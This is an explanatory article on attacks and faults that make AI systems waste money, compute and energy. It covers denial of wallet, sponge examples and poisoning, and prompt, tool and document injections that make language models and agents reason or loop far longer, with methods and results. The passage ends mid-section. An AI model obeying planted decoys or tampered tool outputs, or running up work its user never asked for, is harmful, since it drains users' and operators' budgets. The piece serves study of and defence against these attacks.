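# AI harms that drain money, compute and time, and why content-based safety tests miss them

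## What is a harm of cost rather than content?

A resource-draining harm is a loss of money, computing power, energy or time that an AI system's behaviour causes, whether or not its output is objectionable. The loss comes from the amount of work the system does to produce the output, so even an accurate and polite answer can cause it. Whoever pays for that work bears the loss. Some of these losses come from attacks, and others happen by accident when a program runs longer than its task needs and nobody notices until the bill arrives.

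*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of such a harm. The researchers gave an open language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 261 requests that each needed one outside tool, a program the model can call for something it cannot do alone, such as looking up a weather forecast. With ordinary tools, the model wrote an average of 260 tokens (short words or parts of words) per request. The researchers then rewrote the descriptions and messages that the model reads from those tools to prolong the exchange, and the average rose to 81,830 tokens, about 315 times as many. In 96.2% of the requests, the exchange became much longer and the user still got a correct result; the success rate with ordinary tools was 98.1%. A safety test that judges only what the output says would have passed these answers.

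The 315 is an amplification factor, which is the cost under attack divided by a baseline cost, here the cost of the same requests with untouched tools. Across six models and two sets of requests, this experiment gave factors from about 66 to 658. A higher factor doesn't always mean more tokens. Mistral Large had the factor of 658, writing 57,255 tokens instead of 87. Llama wrote more tokens under attack, and Mistral Large's factor was higher only because its baseline was so low. The experiment ran in a simulator, so no real customers were charged.

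### Tokens, prices and memory

Companies that sell access to language models mostly charge by the token, and a model produces text one token at a time. At each step it uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next, then picks one and adds it to the text. It stops when it picks a special end marker or reaches a length limit. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 1,000 passes through the network, and later passes tend to need more computation because there is more text to take into account.

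Providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens because hardware can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but must generate a reply one token at a time. In November 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, had GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for the model of that name. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), lists prices for a range of slightly older models, for which output costs from three to about eight times as much as input.

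A customer can count the input tokens before sending a request, but OpenAI tells developers that this count does not predict the number of output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a model from earlier in 2026, lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens per reply. At that model's list price of $50 per million output tokens, a reply of that length costs $6.40.

Customers may never see much of this output. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, explains that customers cannot see these reasoning tokens but pay for them at the output rate. The sample reply in the guide has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, so the customer sees only 162 of the tokens they pay for. On harder problems the reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and if the model hits its length limit while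 still reasoning, the customer pays and gets no visible answer. Developers can ask for more or less reasoning effort. OpenAI tells its enterprise customers that more effort does not change the price per token but can change the number of tokens, and so the total cost.

Long replies also take up memory. As a model generates a reply, it stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value (KV) cache, which saves recomputing them at each step. The cache sits in the graphics processor's memory and grows with every token. Providers usually serve many requests on the same processors, so a long reply leaves less memory for the rest. Zhou and colleagues ran 25 queries at a time on a machine with eight high-end processors, and their attack pushed peak use of the cache to between 35% and 74%, depending on the model. It also slowed down a harmless workload running alongside. The percentages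 would differ on other hardware, but long replies would still leave less memory for other requests.

### The agent loop and the bill

The model in the opening case could spend so much because it was working as an agent, a language model that calls tools in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program on the user's side, the host, combines its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool request. If it returns a tool request, the host carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a reply with no tool request. The tools may run on the user's machine or on a tool server, an outside program that offers functions to agents,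 often through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Bolin notes that one user message can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each call makes the prompt longer.

A session's bill is then a sum over calls to the model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, a study of runaway costs in agents, use a formula that amounts to this:

*C* = Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ × *a* + *o*ᵢ × *b*)

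Here *p*ᵢ and *o*ᵢ are the numbers of input and output tokens in the *i*-th call, *a* is the price of one input token and *b* the price of one output token. Take round prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose the first prompt is 10,000 tokens long, the model writes 500 tokens at each call, and each tool result adds another 1,500. Every prompt is then 2,000 tokens longer than the last, and a task that takes three calls costs 43.5 cents:

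| Call | Input tokens | Input cost | Output tokens | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (requests a tool) | 10,000 | $0.100 | 500 | $0.025 | $0.125 |
| 2 (requests a tool) | 12,000 | $0.120 | 500 | $0.025 | $0.145 |
| 3 (answers the user) | 14,000 | $0.140 | 500 | $0.025 | $0.165 |
| Session | 36,000 | $0.360 | 1,500 | $0.075 | $0.435 |

The user reads the output of the third call, which costs 2.5 cents. The other 41 cents pay for text that the user may never look at, and an attack or a fault can increase that amount through more calls, longer inputs or longer outputs without changing the answer. Real invoices also include discounts and tool fees. Providers discount input that they have processed recently, from $8 to $0.40 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI charges separately for some tools, such as $10 per thousand web searches.

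A large bill is a harm only to the extent that it exceeds what the task needed. Some tasks are hard, and OpenAI recommends its highest effort settings for work such as deep research and security review, where the customer wants the long run and benefits from it. Nobody can measure the excess directly. Zhou and colleagues compared runs of the same requests with and without the tampered tools, but in everyday use there is usually no second run to compare with.

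### Who pays

The most obvious victim is a customer on metered billing, whose charges rise with every token. But the user often isn't the one who pays. A company that puts an agent on its website pays the model provider for every conversation, so a stranger with no account at the provider can run up the company's charges. Firms that run open models on their own hardware aren't billed for tokens, but they lose electricity and machine time. Energy use in Zhou and colleagues' experiments rose by a factor of 100 to 560.

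Under a flat monthly subscription, the provider, not the subscriber, absorbs the cost of extra tokens, at least up to a point, because they bring in no extra revenue. OpenAI sets five-hour and weekly limits on the use included in its plans, and a subscriber whose agent wastes that allowance loses working time instead of money.

Other customers may also get slower replies, or none. Zhang and colleagues write in their survey that when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 launched in January 2025, heavy traffic and long chains of reasoning together used up the available capacity and disrupted the service. This example is shaky because DeepSeek at the time blamed a cyberattack for its limits on new registrations. The general mechanism does not depend on it, though, because the effect on neighbouring workloads also showed up under controlled conditions.

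A provider that charges by the token can profit from its customers' wasted tokens. The survey describes a scenario, with no documented case, in which such a provider designs its models to be needlessly wordy. A customer who cannot see the reasoning tokens would have a hard time ruling this out.

### Denial of wallet

Security researchers use the term "denial of wallet" for deliberately driving up another party's bill. The name plays on denial of service, an older attack that floods a website with requests until it stops working. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) presents what they describe as the first academic analysis of the idea. It covers serverless computing, in which a developer uploads small functions to a cloud platform that runs them on request and charges for the running time. Because the platform adds capacity as traffic grows, a serverless application can keep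 running through a flood of requests that would crash an ordinary server, and the developer pays for all of it. The paper defines the attack as "intentional mass, and continual, invocation of serverless functions" that ends in the victim's financial exhaustion.

They credit an earlier report by the Open Web Application Security Project with one of the first printed uses of the phrase. Dorsett, Mann and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures*, trace the idea further back to "economic denial of sustainability", a 2008 term for attacks that exploit the way cloud systems scale up automatically. In a conference poster, Kelly and colleagues also count click fraud, where fake clicks use up an advertiser's budget, among the older ways of inflating a bill.

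Two observations from the 2021 paper apply well to language models. An attacker who wants to run up a high bill can have a program send requests at an unremarkable rate for months, so that the traffic looks like an ordinary customer's. If there is a hard limit on use, the attacker can still do harm by using up the limit, which locks out legitimate users. Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack, however, and four years later Dorsett and colleagues still found detailed reports scarce and relied on simulations to estimate the damage.

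Zhang, Xia and colleagues apply the term to agents. Their attacker controls what an already approved tool sends back, and the victim's own host pays to process it. In the serverless case, a large bill takes many requests because a function stops at a timeout, most commonly five minutes. With an agent, a single honest request from a legitimate user can be enough to start a very expensive session.

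### Overthinking and unbounded drift

An attack or an accident can make a model generate more than it should. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues sort these cases by whether the extra text is still about the task and whether the model is still on course to stop.

In overthinking, the model stays on the subject and finishes normally, but takes far too long because it adds redundant reasoning or description. The survey's example is a reasoning model that deliberates at length and repetitively over a sum like 2+3. In unbounded drift, the model loses the task, the ability to stop, or both. It may repeat a phrase until it hits the length limit, or several agents may keep triggering each other. Length alone does not distinguish the two, since a long run can be overthinking and a shorter one can be drift. The survey also recognizes that overthinking can turn into drift, and it classifies such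 cases by whatever mainly keeps the generation going.

The distinction is useful because a model stuck in a loop is fairly conspicuous, while overthinking can be mistaken for diligence. But the scheme fits agents less well, as the opening case shows. The user's task was completed and the loop ended, which suggests overthinking, yet nearly all the tokens were filler unrelated to the task, which suggests drift. The survey classifies the case as drift, but acknowledges that strict categories are difficult for agents because the cost can build up across tool calls, memory and several models at once.

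### Stolen access

Some very large AI bills come from stolen access, which is a different problem. A thief who gets hold of a company's account or access key can use its models, or resell the access, and leave the company to pay. The loss may look identical on the invoice, but the model behaves normally and answers each request at the usual cost. The remedy is to guard keys and watch for strange logins, and testing the model would reveal nothing. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also exclude this case by assuming an attacker who holds none of the victim's credentials and never calls the model provider directly.

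LeechHijack, an attack that both they and the survey describe, comes close to that line. A malicious tool inserts the attacker's computing jobs into someone else's agent, giving the attacker free use of a model, as a thief would have. It still counts as a resource-draining harm here because the agent does work its user never asked for, during a session the user started.

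## How can an input raise a neural network's energy use?

Security researchers were devising attacks to increase neural networks' time and energy use before chatbots became common. In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues noticed that a network can use very different amounts of time and energy on two inputs of the same size. They searched for the inputs that used the most and called them sponge examples. The energy for one run depends mostly on the number of arithmetic operations and memory accesses. An input can increase both by leaving fewer zeros for the hardware to skip or by making the network process a longer sequence.

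### Filling in the zeros

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum. In image networks that function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results, called activations, therefore include many zeros. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the next layer's sums, so some chips skip those multiplications and don't fetch the corresponding weights.

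The size of this saving also limits the attack. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, give the ideal case: if a fraction ρ of the activations is zero, the hardware does only 1 − ρ of the full work. An attacker who fills in every zero can then multiply the work by at most

1 / (1 − ρ)

The attack can at most double energy use if half the activations are normally zero, and at most quadruple it if three quarters are. It does not raise energy use on a chip that never skips zeros.

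### Lengthening the sequence

An attacker can do more to raise the energy use of networks that process text. Before the network runs, a program splits the text into tokens from a fixed dictionary of common words and word parts. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", whose 16 letters become four tokens. One typing mistake raises that to seven, and a 16-character string of letters and slashes can become 16 tokens.

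Like a chatbot, a translation network takes the whole input into account for each token it writes, so the work grows roughly with

input tokens × output tokens

By this estimate, an input that splits into three times as many tokens and leads to a translation ten times as long uses about 30 times as much energy. This factor can keep growing until the system reaches a limit on length, because the ceiling from zero-skipping doesn't apply here.

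### Searching for sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues found most of their examples with a genetic algorithm. It starts with a pool of random inputs and measures how much time or energy the network uses to process each one. It keeps the tenth that used the most, combines pairs of them (the left part of one sentence with the right part of another, or a random mix of pixels from two images), makes some random changes and repeats. An attacker needs only a way to measure time or energy and enough access to send many queries. In nearly all their text experiments, the gains levelled off within about 100 rounds.

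They also used a gradient method, which calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the activations, then adjusts the image to make activations larger in every layer at once. This requires the network's weights. They used it only on images because it relies on tiny changes to the input, which can't be made to a word.

The table shows the genetic algorithm's results on text when it also had access to the network's internals. The factors compare sponge examples with ordinary text of the same size, both run on a graphics processor (GPU).

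| Task | Input size | Energy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 50 | 2.2× | 1.3× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| Translating English to French | 15 | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| Translating English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| Translating English to Russian | 15 | 26.4× | 22.9× |

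Translation is vulnerable because both the input and the output can grow. The two judging tasks return only a label, so there is no output to lengthen. The pronoun task is harder to explain this way, but its energy use rose with input size, from 9 times normal at size 15 to 27 times at size 50. Random strings also raised its energy use to 13.5 times normal, so an attacker could do harm without searching for more effective inputs.

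An attacker who can't query or measure the target model has to reuse examples made for another model, and these work less well. Sponge examples evolved on one English-to-German translator multiplied GPU energy use by 41 on that translator, but by only 1.8 to 2.8 on three others.

The researchers also attacked Microsoft's commercial translation service, knowing nothing about its design and using only response times to guide their search for slow inputs. Ordinary inputs took 1 millisecond on average. The slowest 50-character sponge example took 6 seconds, 6,000 times as long, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. Four separate runs all found very slow inputs.

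The factor of 6,000 may overstate the extra computing, though. The researchers' own translation models took about 50 to 250 milliseconds for ordinary text on a GPU. The researchers suspected that Microsoft's service stored earlier translations and returned them almost instantly, which would have lowered the baseline. Even so, six seconds is a long time to translate 50 characters. The researchers reported the problem to Microsoft and worked with the company to add sponge examples to a public catalogue of attacks on AI.

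### Why images were harder to attack

On image classifiers, the same researchers raised energy use by only 1% to 3% over ordinary photographs, and that was on a simulated chip that skips calculations involving zeros. Most image classifiers crop or scale every picture to a standard size and return one label, so an attacker can't make the input or output longer. An attacker can still give the chip fewer zeros to skip, but this had little potential to raise energy use. For ResNet-18, a common image network, skipping zeros cut the simulated chip's energy use by only 13% on ordinary photographs, so eliminating every zero would have raised it by at most about 15%.

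The search was also more elaborate than it needed to be. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, noticed that the sponge images had mostly flat, evenly coloured surfaces, and worked out why. Each filter in an image network responds to a particular pattern, such as an edge. A flat surface has no pattern, so the filters' outputs bunch up close to zero. The network then rescales and shifts these outputs by amounts fixed in training, a step called batch normalization, and applies ReLU. An output stays above zero only if it starts above the threshold

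θ = μ − βs/γ

where μ and s are the average and spread of that filter's outputs during training, and β and γ are a learned shift and a learned positive scale. In common networks θ is negative more often than positive, so outputs bunched near zero tend to survive together. A busy image gives widely spread outputs, and more of them fall below θ and become zero.

An attacker can push more of a network's activations above zero with nearly uniform random noise, which takes almost no time to make. On ResNet-18, 59% of activations after ReLU were above zero for ordinary photographs, compared with 67% for the two 2020 methods and 71% for the noise. The noise did slightly worse than the older methods on some other networks, but those methods took between 23 and 136 minutes to make one image. Picking the 100 photographs that produced the most activations above zero, out of 50,000 ordinary ones, worked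 nearly as well. Müller and Quiring point out that underwater scenes and pictures with a lot of sky are naturally uniform, so a camera can capture energy-intensive inputs with no attacker involved. However, they measured activations rather than energy, and making the attack easier to prepare doesn't raise the low ceiling on its effect.

### Sponge poisoning

An attacker who uses sponge examples has to keep sending them. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) moved the attack to training in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, so that the finished network uses more energy on every input, including ordinary ones. The attacker might be an outside firm that trains the network for a client, or one of many parties that contribute training updates.

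Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error, *L*. In 5% to 15% of the updates, the attacker instead reduces

*L* − λ*E*

where *E* approximates the number of nonzero activations and λ sets the strength of the attack. Each activation φ adds φ²/(φ² + σ) to *E*, with σ a very small number, so a zero adds nothing and almost anything else adds close to 1. Keeping *L* in the formula protects the network's accuracy, which is what the client is likely to check.

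Across two networks and three sets of images, poisoning raised energy use by 12% to 57%. Accuracy never fell by more than 2.4 percentage points and sometimes rose. The largest increase in energy use was in a network that sorted celebrity photographs. Skipping zeros reduced that network's energy use to 62.7% of the full amount before the attack but only to 98.4% afterwards, so the chip saved almost no energy. Further training with the sign of λ reversed could repair the networks, but it took as many resources as training new ones.

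Those energy figures come from a simulator built by Shumailov and colleagues. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested poisoned networks on real phones. On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 processor, a long run of image classification used 16% of the battery with a clean network and 20% to 21% with a strongly poisoned one. Poisoning had no clear effect on an older Snapdragon 845, and the researchers concluded that newer chips with better accelerators may be more vulnerable.

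The evidence is weak, because Android doesn't let outside researchers measure energy precisely and their readings disagreed. On the newer phone, logged power rose by 12% for one poisoned network and fell by about 1% for another, although the battery reading rose for both. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) also found only marginal differences in energy, and removing neurons from the poisoned networks reduced energy use and delay.

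### Spiking networks

The attack can raise energy use more in spiking neural networks, which save energy because their neurons are inactive most of the time. Each neuron builds up a charge as signals arrive and sends out a spike when the charge crosses a threshold. Each spike causes one small operation at every connection leading out of the neuron, and without spikes the chip uses almost no energy. Designers want these networks for always-on, battery-powered sensors.

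In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (July 2026), Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked three spiking neural networks (SNNs). Two processed signals from event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures, and one processed sound. An attack computed separately for each input increased the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 and left at least 98% of the predictions unchanged. For the hand-gesture network, it altered only about 0.1% of the input. But preparing the attack took about four minutes per gesture on a powerful GPU, and a working device may need to classify tens or hundreds of inputs per second.

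Their universal attack avoids this delay by applying one fixed pattern of changes to every input. Building the pattern takes about a minute and 100 to 200 training examples. An attacker could then apply it through tampered sensor software, or perhaps with a fixed light in the camera's view. The universal attack raised the number of operations by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24, and it is easier to notice because it lowers the network's accuracy.

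| Network | Normal energy per input | Custom attack | Universal attack | Accuracy lost under universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.40 mJ | 5.06 mJ | 4.04 mJ | 8.0 points |
| Spoken digits | 0.059 mJ | 0.093 mJ | 0.073 mJ | 10.35 points |
| Hand gestures | 8.98 mJ | 22.22 mJ | 9.79 mJ | 5.6 points |

Raptis and Stratigopoulos calculated these energies (in millijoules) rather than measuring them on a chip. They counted operations and multiplied by 23.6 picojoules, the published energy of one operation on Intel's Loihi 1 chip. This leaves out the power a chip draws regardless of spikes, so the percentage increase for a whole device would be smaller.

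The absolute amounts are small too. If the gesture network classified one input per second for a year, the universal attack would add about 25.5 kilojoules (7 watt-hours) to the roughly 283 kilojoules it would have used anyway. The extra is less than half of what a typical phone battery holds. That could matter for few devices other than sensors that have to run for months on a small battery.

### Where the attack still matters

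Replacing zeros with nonzero values raises energy use only on hardware or software that skips zeros, and the GPUs that run most large models generally don't. Standard GPU code does not automatically skip scattered zeros, according to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down. Richter and colleagues explain that GPU threads run in lockstep and read memory in long, regular blocks, so finding scattered nonzero values cancels much of the saving from skipping zeros. Many newer networks have also replaced ReLU with smoother functions that don't naturally produce zeros. A chatbot in a data centre is therefore a poor target for this attack.

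The exposed systems are mostly small. They include phones whose neural processors skip zeros, specialized accelerators for image networks, and neuromorphic chips, which are built for spiking networks. Some ordinary processors also run software that takes advantage of zeros. Language models could become exposed too. Richter and colleagues trained one to produce many more zeros, which removed up to 76% of its multiplications. They project that it would run up to 5.4 times as fast on Intel's Loihi 2 chip as the same model without the extra zeros. They did not study attacks, but an input that made the model produce fewer zeros could reduce that gain.

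Attacks that lengthen a network's computation don't depend on zero-skipping, and they affect image models as well as text models. Many object detectors first propose a large number of boxes around possible objects and then compare them to remove duplicates. Gu and colleagues note that the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so an image that produces thousands of false boxes can slow the system badly. Today's language models are vulnerable in the same way as the translation models of 2020, and they can produce much longer outputs.

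## How can a language model be made to write or think for too long?

A language model keeps writing until it produces a stop token, which marks the end of the reply, or reaches a length limit. An attacker who wants a long reply has to delay the stop token.

At every step, the stop token competes with all the other tokens the model could pick. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model picks it with the same probability *q* each time and that the limit is *R* tokens. The average length of a reply is then

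(1 − (1 − *q*)ᴿ) / *q*

If *q*, the chance that a reply ends at any given token, is 1 in 250, replies average about 250 tokens. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, an attack that lowers *q* to 1 in 10,000 raises the average to about 8,060 tokens, 32 times as long. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same attack makes replies only 4 times as long. A low amplification factor may therefore be due to a low limit rather than a weak attack.

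The stop token, which ends a model's output, is very unlikely in the middle of a sentence and very likely after a complete answer. An attacker can try to make it less likely everywhere, or can keep the model from reaching a complete answer. An attacker can also make the model use more tokens to write text of normal length.

### Suppressing the stop token

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) target the stop token directly in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*. Their method, Engorgio, uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would make stopping less likely. These calculations require tiny changes, and words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so Engorgio fills each position in the prompt with a mixture of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary and adjusts their proportions. Over as many as 300 steps, each mixture tends to settle on a single token.

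The search minimizes

Σᵢ P(stop | first *i* tokens) + λ*M*

The sum covers every position up to the length limit, because the attacker can't know where the model would otherwise stop. *M* measures how badly the model predicts the sequence as a whole, and λ sets its weight. When *M* is low, the model is likely to write the rest of the sequence when given the first part, so the attacker uses only the first 32 tokens as the prompt and lets the model write the rest.

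The researchers tested 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, under limits of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. The largest increase was in Samantha, a chat model whose replies grew from 314 tokens to 3,952, with 95% of them reaching the limit. LLaMA-30B's replies grew from 622 tokens to 2,019 under a limit of 2,048. LLaMA-2-7B reached its limit every time, but its replies were only 25% longer because ordinary ones already averaged 819 tokens out of 1,024.

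The same tests included sponge examples, which had worked on translation models in 2020 but had mixed results here. They lengthened the replies of a model called Alpaca from 179 tokens to 834, but slightly shortened those of another model, Samantha.

Engorgio prompts look like strings of unrelated word fragments, so anyone who read one would know that something was wrong. They also work less reliably at a higher "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, because a single unexpected token can make the attack fail. At a temperature of 0.1, 98% of replies from the model StableLM reached the limit, compared with 33% at 0.7. Replies tended to be either very long or very short, and some of the short ones included a statement that the model had not understood the prompt.

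Engorgio was less effective in later tests on newer models. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three reasoning models with grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. Engorgio multiplied token use by 1.3 on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, by 1.5 on QwQ-32b and by 3.4 on gpt-oss-20b. *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Engorgio prompts reduced token use to 81% of normal in a comparison on everyday requests. One model pointed out the random text in its input and gave a short reply. Both groups were promoting their own attacks and had little reason to optimise an older one, but the increases first reported for Engorgio clearly don't hold for newer models.

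### Asking for a long answer

Some requests lengthen replies without containing any strange text. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues added a plain instruction to be thorough and include background, examples and alternatives, the average reply grew from 326 to 887 tokens. The instruction reads like a demanding customer's request, and some customers would find the extra text useful.

Crabs, a 2025 attack also called AutoDoS, automates this approach. According to a survey by Zhang and colleagues, it expands a question into a tree of related queries, so the model has more parts to answer and writes more. The attacker only needs to be able to send text to the model.

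Crabs uses long requests to get long replies. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, ran it on three sets of maths problems. The requests were about 2,450 to 2,650 tokens long and the replies averaged 8,209 to 11,207 tokens, or only three or four output tokens per input token. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary baseline or the accuracy of the answers.

A reader would see a long, detailed request and a long, detailed reply, with no sign of a malfunction. Whether the exchange does harm depends mostly on whether the person who made the request is also paying for the reply.

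### Opening the reply with doubt

The Chatter Attack, published by Miao and colleagues in November 2026, targets models that reason before they answer. It tries to control only the first few tokens of the reply. Earlier attacks tried to steer a whole long reply, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. The attacker searches for a 20-token prefix that, placed before an ordinary question, makes the model begin with a short phrase suggesting a change of approach. Such phrases are fairly easy to elicit because reasoning models often write them anyway.

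The first part of the search makes the opening phrase more likely. A second part adjusts the prefix so that, when the model later writes words such as "wait" or "however", it gives more weight to that opening. A third makes the model less certain about each next token. The reason for the third part follows from an exact relation:

log *h* = Δ − *H*

*h* is the probability of stopping at a given step, and Δ is the amount by which the stop token's score exceeds the probability-weighted average score. *H* is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. If Δ stays the same and *H* rises, *h* must fall. The researchers then derive a lower bound on the expected length, using a formula like the one at the start of this section. That step is less secure because it assumes that more attention to the opening phrase lowers Δ.

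On GSM8K, the attack raised the small DeepSeek model's output from 424 tokens to 13,346, a factor of 31.5, under a limit of 16,384. The first part of the search alone raised the output to 8,088 tokens. The attack had less effect on the other two reasoning models, raising token use by a factor of 3.3 on QwQ-32b and 7.8 on gpt-oss-20b.

This version of the attack needs the model's weights, but a second version needs only a limited number of queries. It builds a statistical model of which prefixes work, tries the most promising one and updates its estimates after each reply. It reached 7,847 tokens on the small DeepSeek model, or 18.5 times the normal length.

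The small DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70.4% on GSM8K and from 92.5% to 16.4% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. This was mainly because many replies reached the limit before giving an answer, and a test of correctness would catch those failures.

The prefix is visible gibberish, and the reasoning can be odd too. In one published example, the question was about babysitting wages, but the model treated the prefix as part of the problem and wrote about an encryption method it could not identify. The reasoning ran to 16,384 tokens. The researchers describe the effect as self-doubt, but here the model was working on the wrong problem, which is closer to unbounded drift than to overthinking.

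Prefixes made for one model had less effect on others. Two sets of prefixes, made on the small DeepSeek model and gpt-oss-20b, raised token use on GSM8K by 24% on the full DeepSeek-R1 and by a factor of 2.2 on OpenAI's o3. Accuracy hardly changed on either model, so these smaller increases were also harder to notice.

The most recent test used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, through its commercial service. The table shows the average number of output tokens under the query-only version of the attack.

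| Tasks | Normal | Under attack | Factor | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 | 2,620 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 1,888 | 5,703 | 3.0 | 3,815 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 3,267 | 10,577 | 3.2 | 7,310 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | 5,980 | 15,316 | 2.6 | 9,336 |

As with Mistral Large, the highest factor comes from a low baseline. A victim would lose more than three times as many tokens on each Terminal-Bench task as on each GSM8K question. The researchers give no accuracy figures for this model, so it is unclear whether the tasks succeeded under attack.

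### Decoy problems in documents

OverThink, an attack that Kumar, Roh and colleagues published in 2025, puts a decoy problem into a document that a model may retrieve while answering someone else's question. A user with an ordinary request may therefore trigger the attack unknowingly. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) describes these decoys as harmless reasoning tasks. They contain no forbidden request, so a filter for dangerous content has nothing to detect.

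The model works on the decoy in its reasoning, then answers the user's question. Because many services hide the reasoning, the user may see only an ordinary answer and a larger bill. The attacker needs a way to add text to something the model will read, but doesn't need access to the model or the user's account.

Miao and colleagues tested four versions of OverThink on 100 GSM8K questions. Two used handcrafted decoys, and two used decoys that GPT-5-mini had improved over ten rounds. Each range below covers the two versions of one kind.

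| Model | Normal tokens | Handcrafted decoys | Improved decoys | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (7-billion version) | 424 | 500–601 | 533–851 | 99.4% | 90.7–99.7% |
| QwQ-32b | 991 | 807–2,314 | 1,509–2,276 | 99.5% | 97.7–99.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 253 | 201–249 | 825–859 | 97.8% | 97.2–98.3% |

The improved decoys always lengthened the output, by a factor of up to 3.4, while the handcrafted ones sometimes shortened it. QwQ-32b and gpt-oss-20b kept nearly all their accuracy, so the extra computation would be hard to notice from their answers. The smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92.5% to between 63.6% and 85.7%.

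These factors are much lower than the Chatter Attack's, and they come from maths questions rather than searches through long documents, where the attack would normally take place. But even a modest factor could be costly if many people's models retrieve the page with the planted text.

### Searching with queries alone

Most commercial providers keep their models' weights secret, but an outsider can still send text, read the reply and measure its length. Two attacks need only this access to search for inputs that make the reply longer.

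The first is ThinkTrap, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, presented at a security conference in February 2026. Language models represent each token internally as a long list of numbers. A 100-token prompt corresponds to more than 400,000 numbers in a large open model, far too many to adjust by trial and error. ThinkTrap instead adjusts a much shorter list, *z*, and expands it with a fixed random matrix *A*:

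*E* = *Az*

*E* has enough numbers for a whole prompt. To turn it into text, the attacker picks the closest token at each position from the vocabulary of another, openly available model. The attacker then sends the text to the target, counts the tokens in the reply and changes *z* to try to get a longer one. The attacker pays for every long reply during the search but can reuse the finished prompts.

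According to Li and colleagues, the search found prompts that caused excessively long replies from commercial GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini services. To measure the effect on other users, they set up their own server with 16 processors. Five attack requests a minute raised response times by up to 100 times and reduced the server's throughput to as little as 1% of normal. In extreme cases the server failed completely. Many services allow about ten requests a minute, so an attacker could stay within the usual limit. A large provider has far more than 16 processors, though, so these figures don't show that a handful of requests could disrupt one.

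The prompts from such a search are hard to read and contain no genuine question for the model to answer. Wang, Cao and colleagues, who published the second attack in May 2026, instead start from real maths problems and damage their logic. They split each problem into its premises and its final question. A genetic algorithm then swaps questions or premises between problems, deletes premises and adds unrelated ones. The result reads like a school exercise, but its question may be about a different situation from the one its facts describe.

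The algorithm keeps the problems with the highest scores on

*f* = α × length + (1 − α) × hesitation

The researchers measured length as the number of reasoning tokens and hesitation as the number of words that signal second thoughts, and put both on a common scale. Searching for both produced longer replies than searching for length alone. On MATH, a set of competition problems, replies averaged 6,258 tokens when the search used length alone (α = 1) and 18,315 when it also counted hesitation (α = 0.7). The researchers suggest that a search for length alone gets stuck on inputs that make a model wordy and misses those that make it keep starting again.

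The whole search took about 60 queries per model. The table gives average output tokens on MATH. The middle column covers problems where other researchers had removed a premise by hand.

| Model | Original problems | Missing premise | Genetic algorithm | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 355 | 4,323 | 8,817 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 3,618 | 7,184 | 13,007 | 3.6 |
| GPT-o3 | 416 | 1,177 | 1,618 | 3.9 |
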